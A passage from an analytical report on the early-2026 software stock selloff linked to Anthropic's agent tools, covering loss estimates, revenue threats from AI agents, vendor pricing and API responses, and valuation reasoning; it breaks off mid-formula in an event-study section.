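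Reports of the selloff put the losses in market value at $285 billion to $2 trillion. The totals differ mostly because they cover different dates and sets of companies.

| Loss | Period | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | 3 February | Software, financial services and asset management | Easton and colleagues |
| $611 billion | 2–6 February | 164 companies in the same three sectors | Bloomberg |
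| $830 billion | 28 January–4 February | S&P 500 Software & Services | ITPro, citing Reuters |
| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days to 4 February | Holdings of IGV | Ford and Reinicke |
| About $1 trillion | 28 January–5 February | S&P 500 Software & Services | Singh and Ahmed |
| $1.6 trillion | 2026 to early February | Holdings of State Street's software fund | iTiger |
| About $2 trillion | Twelve months, from the peak | Software companies | JPMorgan |

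The totals overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The $285 billion is one day's loss and includes lenders and financial data companies. The two totals of about $1 trillion cover only software companies over roughly a week, including the day of Microsoft's results. Microsoft's $357 billion is more than a third of the S&P 500 group's loss.

The $830 billion figure has the weakest source of the totals in the table. ITPro attributed it to Reuters but paired it with an index fall of "nearly 5%", which is too small to account for that loss. iTiger's *'Software-mageddon' leaves investors bargain-hunting but wary*, a republished Reuters analysis, reported a 13% fall in a week and a loss of more than $800 billion. At that rate, a 5% fall would have erased only about $310 billion. The $830 billion makes sense as the loss over all six sessions to 4 February. The index was then worth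 roughly $5.3 trillion, so Thursday's 4.6% fall erased about $250 billion more, bringing the total to the $1 trillion that Singh and Ahmed reported.

Two published accounts of the losses give periods that their sources don't support. On 5 February Fortune (2026) wrote, citing Bloomberg, that software companies had lost as much as $1 trillion in a single day, but Bloomberg's figure covered seven days. On 10 February Edwards (2026) wrote in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull market* that the $2 trillion loss had occurred in the previous week, but the JPMorgan note that Edwards quotes in the next paragraph gives the period as twelve months. Over those twelve months, software shares fell 34% and their weight in the S&P 500 shrank from 12.0% to 8.4%.

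*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* makes a smaller error in treating the $285 billion as the loss of an S&P software index. Easton and colleagues' total also includes financial services companies and asset managers.

### Cybersecurity companies and IBM, 20 to 23 February

On Friday 20 February Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security. The tool searches a company's code for security flaws, ranks them by severity, explains each one and proposes a repair for a person to review. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and checking software components, lost nearly a quarter of its value that day. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* described JFrog's specialised controls as directly exposed to AI agents.

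Investors also sold shares in security companies that do quite different work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CrowdStrike, which mainly protects computers and networks against intruders, closed down almost 8%, and Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, closed down just over 8%. Okta, which manages employees' logins, lost about 9%. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF fell 4.9% to its lowest level since November 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026).

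The decline continued on Monday 23 February. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reported falls that day of around 11% for CrowdStrike and Zscaler and roughly 6% for Okta and Fortinet. This brought CrowdStrike's loss over two sessions to about 18%.

IBM fell further that Monday, after Anthropic announced that Claude Code could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM's mainframe computers. Anthropic said such work had once taken "armies of consultants" years. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) reported that IBM closed down 13.2%, its steepest one-day fall since 18 October 2000. According to Longport, the shares closed at $223.35, down 27% so far in February.

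The S&P 500 Software & Services index hit a ten-month low the same day, after the firm Citrini Research described a future of mass unemployment caused by AI. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that an S&P software and services index fell 25% between 12 January and 23 February.

### The partner plugins of 24 February

On Tuesday 24 February, Anthropic presented plugins at a briefing for business customers. It had developed them with established software and data companies, including LSEG, FactSet, Salesforce's messaging program Slack, and the electronic-signature company DocuSign. The plugins covered investment banking, wealth management and human resources, with tasks such as reviewing deals, analysing portfolios and adapting onboarding material to a company's style.

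The January plugins had also contained connectors to other companies' products, but investors had seen the plugins mainly as competition. This time the vendors took part. Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, spoke on a customer panel, and Anthropic showed a video about how Thomson Reuters had rebuilt its legal assistant, CoCounsel, with Anthropic's tools. RELX's LexisNexis announced the same day that it was adding Anthropic's legal plugin to its own AI product, Protégé. The plugin had contributed to a 14% fall in RELX's shares three weeks earlier.

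*US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026) reported that the partners' shares rose between 0.4% and 5.3%. The S&P 500 Software & Services index gained 1.4% and IGV gained 2.4%. Intuit rose 2.8% and Intapp, which sells software to law and accounting firms, rose 7.1% after each announced a separate partnership with Anthropic. The report does not state whether these are closing figures. Law Gazette reported larger gains for the legal publishers, 11% for Thomson Reuters and 5.5% for RELX.

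The rally recovered only a small part of most companies' losses. An index that has fallen 25% must rise by a third to return to its old level, far more than a gain of 1.4%. IBM rose 3.5% on Tuesday but was still about 10% below the previous Friday's price.

Dennis Dick, the chief market strategist at Stock Trader Network, thought software shares had fallen so far that prices already reflected much of the bad news. Troy Rohrbaugh, who helps run JPMorgan's commercial and investment bank, expected the selling to continue for a little while, though he did not find all of it rational. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Rohrbaugh Says Stock Market’s in ‘Sell First’ Mode* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Miami on 2 March that investors were in a "sell first, figure it out later mode". Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork a week later.

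## How AI agents could take revenue from software companies

Within two days in early February, investors sold shares in legal publishers, a maker of tax software and Indian outsourcing companies, although AI agents threaten each in a different way. Investors had five main fears: customers would need fewer seats, employees would stop opening the software their companies subscribe to, customers would build their own tools, AI companies would sell finished work directly, and vendors' margins would shrink as they paid for the AI models behind their own agents. A vendor that is safe from one of these threats can still be vulnerable to another.

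### Fewer seats

If an agent answers half of a retailer's customer enquiries, the retailer may employ fewer support staff, and it will not renew seats for people who have left. The retailer could also cut seats without cutting staff, since employees who open a sales database only to look up a figure may no longer need a seat if an agent can do it for them. Either way, the vendor keeps the customer but loses revenue because it charges per seat.

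If seats fall by a share *s*, the vendor has to raise the price per seat by

1 ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

to earn the same revenue. A 20% cut therefore needs a rise of 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 0.25, or 25%. The rise is always larger than the cut, and the gap widens as the cut grows.

| Cut in seats | Price rise needed | New price of a $50 seat | Equivalent in yearly rises of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | $55.56 | 2.2 years |
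| 20% | 25% | $62.50 | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 43% | $71.43 | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 100% | $100.00 | 14.2 years |

Suppose the customer from the earlier example, with 1,000 seats at $50 a month, gives up 200 of them. The vendor loses $120,000 a year and would have to raise its price by 25% to recover it. The customer could easily afford the increase, since it saves $12 million a year if the 200 departed employees each cost it $60,000. But it will accept the increase only if changing vendors would cost more, so a vendor with close competitors will probably have to accept the smaller contract.

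George Brocklehurst, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that agents break "the link between user growth and revenue growth" for many vendors (Gartner, 2026). His claim depends on agents reducing the number of people who need a program, because customers would still need as many seats, or per-user licenses, if agents only let the same people do more. Vendors of customer support and sales software have the most to lose, because they sell a seat for each worker in jobs that agents can partly do.

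Software companies' best defence is to charge for usage as well as for each user. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined the public price pages of AI companies and cloud platforms in September. Established vendors in the sample mostly kept per-user fees and added a usage charge. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, includes a monthly allowance of requests and charges for any beyond it. Among 29 products with public prices from companies founded on AI, only one offered unlimited use for a per-user fee, while 16 were subscriptions with a usage limit. Another 23 products had no public prices, so the pattern may not hold for the whole industry.

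Usage charges could plausibly replace the revenue from the lost seats. An action by Salesforce's Agentforce agent costs about ten cents, according to the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance. To recover $120,000 a year at that rate, a vendor would have to bill for 1.2 million actions, or about 24 per working day for each of the 200 lost seats. An employee who updates customer records all day may well perform that many actions a day.

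Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a Salesforce contract under which customers pay a fixed fee over two or three years for unlimited use of Agentforce and some other products, regardless of the number of seats or actions. The fee protects Salesforce's revenue until the contract ends, when the customer can renegotiate.

All these defences assume that the customer uses the vendor's own agent, or that the vendor can charge an outside agent for access.

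### Loss of the interface

A salesperson who asks Claude to update a customer's record and schedule a call may never open the customer database. Claude works through a connector, and the database stores the result. Gartner uses the term "agentic arbitrage" for agents completing tasks across several systems, which reduces people's need for each system's own screens. The database vendor risks becoming a supplier of storage behind another company's product. It can no longer show new features to users who don't open its software, and staff who know only the agent's message box need little retraining if their employer switches databases.

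*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) explains why companies might choose such an arrangement. If a company links each of its 20 programs directly to all the others, it has to maintain 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 links. If each program connects once to a common standard such as MCP, 20 links are enough. The paper predicts an hourglass structure, with a personal interface at the top, a thin layer of standards in the middle, and many specialised agents competing at the bottom. Companies have long bought large vendors' whole suites partly because the programs come already linked, and those links would be worth much less in an hourglass structure.

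Both authors founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for agents in business, so they have a stake in the prediction. They say it holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of agents and services involved, and if the owners of the middle layer don't use it to restrict access.

Gartner estimated in July 2026 that up to $234 billion of spending on business applications is at risk from agentic arbitrage between then and 2030. It expects this to be roughly 20% of application SaaS spending by 2030, which implies a total of about $1.17 trillion. Spending at risk is broader than lost revenue, because Gartner expects existing vendors' new products to take some of the money from their old ones and newcomers to take the rest. Brocklehurst called the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis". Gartner did not explain in the announcement how it arrived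 at the figure.

A year earlier, Gartner (2025) had projected that, in the best case, agentic AI would bring in more than $450 billion of application software revenue by 2035, about 30% of the total. Both forecasts can come true, and some of the same money may appear in each, first as seat fees at risk and later as fees for agents. Channel Dive reported that Gartner also expected software spending to grow by roughly 12% through 2030, presumably per year. At that rate, a vendor could lose some business to agents and still grow.

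#### Why vendors may keep control

Besides data, a system of record holds permissions and a history of approvals. If an employee tells an agent to pay a $40,000 invoice, the permissions determine whether that employee may approve the amount, and the history lets an auditor check later who approved it. An agent that copied the data elsewhere would soon be working from outdated figures without these controls. It therefore needs the vendor's software, and the vendor sets the terms on which it may connect.

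SAP, whose software runs the accounts and supply chains of many large companies, set such terms on 27 April. They cover its application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands through which other programs use SAP's software. According to a presentation by SAP (2026), autonomous agents and anyone extracting data on a large scale may use the APIs only through an architecture that SAP endorses. SAP also limits and monitors traffic.

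SAP gives a technical reason, saying that automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and causes sudden loads that its interfaces were not built to handle. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, said the company would provide interfaces but had to slow them when millions of calls arrived, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. SAP says customers can still use any outside AI platform that connects through an endorsed method.

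The research firm Forrester sees a commercial plan behind SAP's API policy. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) explains that a Microsoft finance agent has to go through one of SAP's own agents to get data from a company's SAP ledger, which lets SAP measure the traffic and eventually bill for it. SAP made this exchange free until the end of 2026 but had not published its 2027 prices when Forrester wrote in May. In *New SAP API Policy*, SAP's German-speaking user group, DSAG, asked for clear and early notice of any new charges.

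Salesforce has been more open about charging. In April it launched Headless 360, which gives agents access to Salesforce data without the usual screens. Its executives presented the product to investors as a new source of revenue, according to *Salesforce's Headless 360 monetization play could give CIOs a familiar budgeting headache* (2026). But Redress Compliance, a consultancy, points out that the price list gives no rate for two of the types of use it includes, operations on records and starts of automated processes. It expects those two to make up most of what outside agents do.

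Control over access can also drive customers away. Forrester argues that closed systems succeed when their owner has the best product, and that SAP is behind in AI. It compares SAP's policy with Twitter's restrictions on outside developers, which gave Twitter short-term control but pushed developers towards more open alternatives. Yet Forrester advised SAP's customers to freeze new multi-year contracts for outside agents that depend on SAP data, including those of Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. In the short run, a strong system of record can protect itself partly at the expense of other software companies, but a vendor whose product is mainly a convenient interface to data that the customer could keep anywhere cannot do this.

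### Jensen Huang's argument

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, became the best-known critic of the selloff. At a Cisco conference in San Francisco in early February, he called the idea that AI will replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world". He argued that a person or robot with a job to do would use existing tools rather than reinvent them. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools* (2026) also quotes his technical reason, that recent advances in AI are about tool use "because the tools are designed to be explicit".

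Huang repeated the argument later that month, telling CNBC that "the markets got it wrong". He named ServiceNow, SAP and the chip-design programs of Cadence and Synopsys as tools that exist for good reason, Business Today (2026) reported. On a podcast, he imagined a very capable humanoid robot and said it would heat food in the microwave already in the kitchen rather than beam microwaves from its fingers, according to The Decoder's *The idea that AI will destroy software is "ridiculous"*.

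This is convincing as a prediction about engineering. A payroll program applies the same tax table to every employee every month. A model that calculated each payslip from scratch would use far more computing power and sometimes make mistakes.

Agents can use a program heavily without its vendor earning much from them. In Huang's own example, the microwave's manufacturer sells nothing new when the robot learns to press the buttons. If one agent with a single account replaces ten employees who each had a seat, the program may handle just as many records while its vendor loses 90% of the revenue. Salesforce is directly exposed because, as Redress Compliance put it, "the browser was the meter", meaning that for twenty years Salesforce has charged for the people who use its software.

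Vendors can respond by charging for agents. At a ServiceNow event in May, Huang predicted that factory robots would run on top of ServiceNow and that companies would "manage them just like employees". If companies also pay a software fee for each robot, as they do for each employee, vendors will keep a form of per-seat pricing. Fortune (2026), which reported the remark, noted that Nvidia profits from the extra computing that agents need. Huang's argument is a good reason to expect that established programs will remain in use, but it doesn't establish who will pay for that use or how much.

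### Customers build their own tools

A coding agent can quickly write a small program that merges PDF files or tracks office equipment, although rebuilding an accounting system to pay one invoice would be absurd. The more subscriptions a company can replace with small programs like these, the less it needs software vendors.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) examines seven factors that companies weigh when deciding whether to buy a program or build one. For each factor, it considers how AI changes both options, since vendors can use coding agents too.

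| Factor | If the company builds | If it buys | Net effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cost | Development costs much less, upkeep somewhat less | The vendor spreads upkeep over many customers | Strongly towards building for simple tools, hardly any change for core systems |
| Competitive advantage | Custom tools become affordable | Vendors offer more customisation | Towards building where the company's own methods or data matter |
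| Fit with special needs | Agents can meet needs that staff can state clearly | Shared platforms allow only limited changes | Towards building, except where needs are unclear or conflicting |
| Dependence on a supplier | The company owns the code but relies on an AI provider | AI features make it harder to leave | Moderately towards building |
| Speed | Quick for well-defined projects, slower if they must link to other systems | Mature products work at once | Towards building for new kinds of tool |
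| Quality and compliance | Subtle errors, security flaws, immature audit records | Certified products with a track record | Strongly towards buying in regulated fields |
| Skills | Staff must be able to direct agents and check their work | Little expertise needed | Towards buying for companies without such staff |

#### Maintenance and the full cost

Klotz cites a rule of thumb that 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after its initial development. If the share is 70%, agents that cut development costs by 80% reduce the total by only 24%. If they also make everything after development 30% cheaper, the total falls by 45%. Even then, a company that builds its own software bears all of the remaining cost, while a vendor spreads its costs across thousands of customers.

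Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out what each side of the comparison must include. In simplified form:

Cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + lock-in

Cost of building = implementation + verification + migration + hosting and maintenance + expected cost of failure

Verification means checking that the program does what it should. The expected cost of failure is the damage a failure would do multiplied by its probability. The table uses invented figures to apply these formulas to a company that rents 100 seats at $50 a month and is considering building a replacement. It compares a simple project board with a payroll program over three years, assuming for simplicity that both cost the same to rent.

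| Cost over three years | Buy either one | Build the project board | Build the payroll program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $180,000 | | |
| Integration, administration, lock-in | $10,000 | | |
| Implementation | | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Verification | | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Migration | | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance | | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Expected cost of failure | | $10,000 | $50,000 |
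| Total | $190,000 | $165,000 | $245,000 |

In this example, the company should build the project board and rent the payroll program. Building the payroll program would cost $215,000 even if an agent wrote it for free. A company with 1,000 users would pay ten times as much for subscriptions, but its building costs would rise much less, so a vendor's largest customers have the most to gain from leaving.

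A customer does not need to copy a whole product to replace it. Malo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that rents a professional image editor but only crops pictures, removes backgrounds and exports files. A tool with just those functions would meet its needs. They expect narrow, self-contained programs to become worth building first. They add that a customer with a believable plan to build its own software can demand a lower price, even if it never carries out the plan.

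#### Security, liability and the limits of coding agents

Klotz cites a 2024 study in which more than 62% of programs written by language models had exploitable security weaknesses. Models have improved greatly since then, but a company that uses them to build its own software still has to find any remaining weaknesses. The company also takes on liability for the software. If the software fails, the company bears the lost business and any legal penalty, and in some cases its managers may be personally liable. Suppliers of coding agents disclaim responsibility for the code. In finance and medical devices, European rules also require documents and certificates that established vendors have spent years obtaining.

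Agents have found it harder to keep a program working than to write it. Cao tested agents on EvoClaw, a benchmark in which they develop a program through a long series of changes. They scored above 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when each change built on the last, because early errors accumulated. Malo and colleagues studied the Craft suite, an open-source project in which developers and agents produced early versions of 12 programs in 12 days of public work. The programs were modelled on products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. In the project's own plans, the median program is rated 50% ready for real use.

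AI agents are getting better at programming quickly. Malo and colleagues measure the length of a programming task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. They calculate that the length of task leading agents complete half the time has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Recent models also pass 86–92% of the functional tests in a benchmark where they build web applications from short descriptions. Neither measure covers maintaining software for years, and Malo and colleagues found only mixed evidence that customers are changing what they buy.

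Klotz concludes that fears of mass replacement are overstated for most kinds of business software, and recommends that companies build simple utilities and tools that set them apart, but buy regulated or critical systems. The analysis is conceptual and describes the agents of early 2026. Nobody has yet tested it on a large number of companies.

Klotz also expects companies to replace individual modules while keeping the vendor's core system. That could hurt vendors without showing up in cancellation figures, because a customer that builds its own extensions stays but buys fewer add-ons. Gross retention would stay high while net revenue retention fell.

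### AI companies sell the finished work

A company that wants 500 supplier contracts reviewed now pays lawyers, who in turn pay for research databases and document software. An AI company that sold the finished reviews could take revenue from both the lawyers and their suppliers. The same fear applies to market research, financial analysis and outsourced office work.

Cao makes a theoretical case that software customers, who first bought licences and then subscriptions, will increasingly buy results from agents. Cao names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies selling results, but their pricing does not yet fit that description. Gupta found that both companies charge developers for model use through prepaid credits and sell subscriptions to other users.

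Gupta found pricing by result in only one field, customer service. Intercom's Fin agent, for example, costs $0.99 for each customer problem it resolves, with a minimum of 50 a month. This pricing works because both sides can see whether the agent resolved the problem. A contract review is much harder to price this way, since a missed clause may do no harm for years and the client may never learn of it.

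Vendors may gain revenue if they can charge for results. Suppose a support worker resolves 10,000 problems a year using a program that costs $1,200 per seat. If the vendor's agent resolves the same problems at $0.99 each, the vendor earns $9,900. The money comes from the customer's wage budget, which is usually much larger than its software budget. The vendor has to compete with AI companies for that money by offering a better agent or having better access to the customer's records.

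Publishers and professional firms have two main defences, proprietary data and professional responsibility. An agent cannot answer legal questions reliably without current sources, and Anthropic's own legal plugins still rely on Thomson Reuters for access to Westlaw. Proprietary data protects a publisher only if an AI company cannot obtain the same material elsewhere. Many statutes and court decisions are public, so a publisher's strength lies in its commentary, indexing and updates. When a publisher supplies data to an outside agent, its customers no longer work in the publisher's own software, and it risks becoming a supplier behind someone else's product.

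Someone has to answer for legal advice. A client can sue a negligent lawyer, and Anthropic leaves the final review of its plugin's work to licensed attorneys. That responsibility protects lawyers better than the companies that sell them software, because a lawyer who must sign every review can still prepare it with Claude and cancel another program.

### Lower margins

Vendors can respond to many of these threats by adding agents to their own products, but an agent, unlike an extra seat, costs them money every time its model runs. Gupta notes that usage varies by orders of magnitude between customers, so under flat pricing, the cost of serving a few heavy users can use up the profit from many light ones.

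The vendor in the earlier example earns $600,000 a year from 1,000 seats at a gross margin of 80%. If it adds an agent at no extra charge, and 950 users each incur $3 a month in model costs while 50 heavy users each incur $100, the vendor pays $94,200 a year, nearly two thirds of it for the heavy users. Its gross profit falls from $480,000 to $385,800 and its margin to 64%. If it passes the cost on without a markup, its gross profit returns to $480,000, but its margin rises only to 69% because revenue has also grown. A lower margin is therefore bad news for shareholders only if total profit also falls, or if they had expected new revenue to be as profitable as existing revenue.

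AI companies face the same problem with their own subscriptions. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its Pro and Max plans, aimed at the heaviest users of Claude Code and affecting fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to Gupta. A software vendor that rents a model has a further problem if its supplier also sells a competing agent, as Anthropic does with Cowork, because the vendor is then paying a rival it depends on. It can reduce this dependence by supporting several models.

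Falling model prices are vendors' best hope. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of a fixed set of programming exercises cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. Gupta argues that vendors that sell credits can keep such savings because the number of credits in a plan does not change automatically when computing becomes cheaper.

But agents also use more computing per task. In May, Huang put the increase at 1,000% over the generative AI of two years earlier. Competition may force vendors to absorb part of the cost. Salesforce's chief revenue officer, Miguel Milano, said the company was willing to lose money on some AI deals, according to Forrester. A large company can afford this for a few years to keep its customers, but a smaller vendor that has to match the offer may not be able to.

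### Which kinds of software are most at risk

The table rates six kinds of software and data business. The ratings for building follow Klotz's classification where it covers that kind of business. The other ratings are judgments based on the mechanisms described above.

| Kind of product | Fewer seats | Loss of the interface | Customers build | AI companies sell the work | Cost of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
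| Narrow utilities, such as PDF tools and simple dashboards | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Support and sales applications | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Regulated standard applications, such as health records | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Core systems of record, such as accounting and banking platforms | Medium | Medium | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Legal and financial data publishers | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium |
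| Data platforms that charge by use | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Vendors of narrow utilities are in the weakest position because they control little that an agent needs. An agent can do the task itself or write a replacement, and a mistake usually does the customer little harm. Support and sales applications hold valuable records, but their vendors charge per seat, and agents are already taking over part of the work in those jobs. These vendors can sell their own agents, but doing so raises their computing costs.

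Core systems of record are hard to replace, but their vendors still lose revenue if they charge by the seat and their customers employ fewer people. The terms on which outside agents may connect to these systems matter more to the vendors than the quality of any coding agent. Publishers' revenue depends on how much of their material is exclusive.

Platforms that already charge for the volume of data they process are least at risk from agents and may gain from them, since an agent can run many more queries than a person. Salesforce now charges for its data products in a similar way. Its *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets a price of 3,500 credits per million rows processed by one of its data services, falling to 700 for the largest volumes. At Redress Compliance's figure of roughly half a cent per credit, that is about $17.50 and $3.50. A vendor that moves from per-seat to usage-based pricing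 protects itself against cuts in its customers' workforce, but it gives up revenue that customers paid whether or not anyone used the program.

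## Why prices fell before revenue did, and how much was due to Anthropic

Agents had not cut the software industry's revenue much by February 2026. ServiceNow had just beaten profit forecasts, and Bain found that software companies were still keeping around 90% of the previous year's revenue from existing customers. Software shares nonetheless fell by about a quarter in six weeks. A share price reflects all the cash investors expect a company to produce, much of it many years away, so it can fall sharply while forecasts for next year stay the same.

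### How doubt about distant years lowers today's price

Analysts often value a company by forecasting its cash flow for ten years and adding a terminal value for everything after that. They discount later amounts because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now. If *C* is the cash flow in year ten, *g* its yearly growth afterwards and *d* the discount rate, the terminal value at the end of year ten is

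*C* × (1 + *g*) ÷ (*d* − *g*).

Dividing this by (1 + *d*)¹⁰ gives its value today.

Suppose a software company will produce $100 million in cash next year, growing 10% a year through year ten and 3% a year after that. With a discount rate of 10%, growth and discounting cancel out in the first ten years, so each year's cash is worth 100 ÷ 1.1 = $90.9 million today, or $909 million in total. Cash flow in year ten is $235.8 million. The terminal value, which is the value at the end of year ten of all later cash, is 235.8 × 1.03 ÷ 0.07 = $3,470 million, or $1,338 million today. The company is worth about $2,247 million, and 60% of that comes from cash produced after year ten.

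If investors started to expect cash flow to shrink by 3% a year after year ten, the terminal value would fall to 235.8 × 0.97 ÷ 0.13 = $1,759 million, which is worth $678 million today. The company would then be worth about $1,587 million, 29% less, even though the forecast for the first ten years had not changed.

| Cash flow after year ten | Years 1–10 | Later years | Total value today | Change |
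|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | $909m | $1,338m | $2,247m | |
| Stays level | $909m | $909m | $1,818m | −19% |
| Shrinks 3% a year | $909m | $678m | $1,587m | −29% |
| Shrinks 10% a year | $909m | $409m | $1,318m | −41% |

Even a possible decline lowers the company's value. If investors see an even chance of 3% growth and 3% shrinkage, the company is worth $1,917 million, 15% less than before. A 25% fall would require them to put the chance of 3% shrinkage at about 85%, or of 10% shrinkage at about 60%. The February prices therefore implied a good deal of pessimism, unless investors were also demanding a higher return for the risk of owning software shares. Raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% in the first case lowers the value by 14%.

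General interest rates probably did not raise the discount rate for software stocks. US long-term government bond yields showed no clear trend over the winter, according to the March quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which central banks own. Any increase in the discount rate would have had to come mainly from uncertainty about software itself.

Cash flows far in the future matter even more to the valuations of the companies that build the agents. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) uses a similar formula to calculate what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their funding-round valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. In the main calculation, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash flows after year ten.

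Revenue also reacts slowly because of how customers buy software. A customer that decided in February to give up seats may have had to wait months for its contract to end, and software that a company decides not to buy never appears as a loss in the vendor's accounts. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software's share of US investment was still rising. Yet in a survey of organisations, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents.

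Loans offer a partial check on this explanation, because a lender needs the borrower to stay healthy only until it repays. If investors mainly doubted the distant future, software loans should have lost less value than software shares. BIS found that software shares fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, while shares in business development companies, funds that lend heavily to software firms, fell about 10% on average. According to the BIS bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), uncertainty about borrowers' revenue had not yet affected the funds' software loans by July.

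The evidence on the lenders' own shares is less consistent. In March BIS reported that the funds with the most software loans had performed about 5 percentage points worse since October than those with the fewest. But the July bulletin concluded that investors had not priced these funds differently according to their software exposure.

### Other reasons to sell software shares

Doubt about the distant future explains how prices could fall so far, but not what caused the doubt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, attributed the fall to the plugins, as did Zahn. Axios' *Microsoft launches AI tool that competes with Anthropic* was more careful, attributing the selling "in part" to Cowork's launch.

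The plugins cannot account for all of the roughly $1 trillion loss usually cited. The count starts on 28 January, two days before Anthropic published the plugins, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026), so it includes Microsoft's loss on 29 January.

#### Company results

Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow all fell sharply on 29 January, for different reasons. SAP's weak growth in cloud contracts would have disappointed investors with or without AI agents. ServiceNow fell despite good profits, which fits the idea that investors had stopped treating current results as evidence about later years.

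Microsoft closed down 10% that day after reporting slower cloud growth. AI Scroll's *Is This the End of Office Jobs?* gives a fall of 12.1%, which may be a low during trading. By 9 March the shares were down just over 14% since Cowork's release in mid-January, so the one-day fall of 10% accounts for roughly 70% of the decline.

The timing suggests that Microsoft's own results caused most of the fall in its market value, although Axios attributed a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars to Cowork. Fear of agents may have made investors react more harshly to slower growth, but the share price alone is not enough to establish that.

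#### Spending on AI

Investors were also worried about the cost of AI. Large technology companies had announced higher capital spending, mostly for data centres, and BIS reported that this raised fears of disappointing profits. The companies were increasingly borrowing to pay for it, and issued more than $100 billion in bonds in 2025. Microsoft is one of these companies, but Intuit and Thomson Reuters are not, so this worry helps explain the fall on 29 January much better than the fall on 3 February.

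#### Momentum and forced selling

Some investors sell a share because its price has been falling. Others have to sell, for example because they bought with borrowed money and the lender demands more cash when prices drop. Both kinds of selling can push a price lower than the news justifies.

BIS found that US investors moved out of technology shares that had risen strongly and into banks, energy, industry and smaller companies. This shift had many causes and would have hurt software shares even without Cowork. BIS also described forced selling in silver, which fell about 30% in one day in late January, but gave no comparable evidence for software. The "get me out" selling that Jefferies' traders saw and the growth in short selling since September are both consistent with momentum, but neither shows how much of the fall momentum caused.

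#### The Citrini report

On Monday 23 February a report by Citrini Research added to the selling. It described an imagined crisis in 2028 in which many highly paid office workers lose their jobs because of rapid progress in AI, they stop paying their mortgages, and share prices collapse. Millions of people saw the report on social media, and economists and investors argued about it for days.

The S&P 500 fell 1% that Monday. The software companies Datadog and Workday fell 11% and 6%, according to Financial Times data in PE Insights' *Software reset prompts recalibration across private equity portfolios*. The investment firm KKR fell 9%. The report contained no new company results, which suggests that by late February a vivid scenario was enough to make investors sell.

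Citrini's report cannot have caused the earlier falls, since IGV had already lost a quarter of its value by 5 February. But it makes IBM's steep fall that Monday harder to attribute to Anthropic alone. Anthropic's COBOL announcement threatened a specific IBM business, but investors were also selling other companies they considered vulnerable to AI that day.

### The delay between the tools and the plunge

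If Anthropic's tools caused the plunge, investors were slow to react. Cowork came out three weeks before 3 February. Adobe and Salesforce shares fell the day after its release, but there were other possible causes, including the downgrade of Adobe. The plugins came out on a Friday, and investors had all of Monday to sell before the steep falls on Tuesday.

Prices usually react to important public news within minutes. The reaction may have been delayed here because few investors understood the plugins, a set of text files in a public code repository, until somebody drew attention to the legal one. Traders' references to Anthropic's website that Tuesday morning support this explanation. Nervous investors may also have been looking for a reason to sell and found one in the plugins.

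The pattern of losses suggests that Anthropic's legal plugin had a real effect. The companies whose shares fell furthest on 3 February, such as Thomson Reuters, RELX and LegalZoom, sell legal services or professional information. They are based in several countries, and most are not conventional software vendors. The plugin would explain why these companies were hit hardest, whereas worry about data-centre spending or a general move out of technology shares would not.

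The evidence is weaker for Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow, which also fell that day but had been falling for weeks. The plugins covered sales, finance and customer support, so investors had a reason to link them to these companies, but momentum could have caused much the same drop.

### What an event study found around 24 February

An event study separates a share's reaction to news from its usual movement with the market. Researchers first use an earlier period to estimate how the share normally moves with a benchmark, such as a stock index. They then calculate the abnormal return, the part of the share's return that the benchmark does not explain:

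abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

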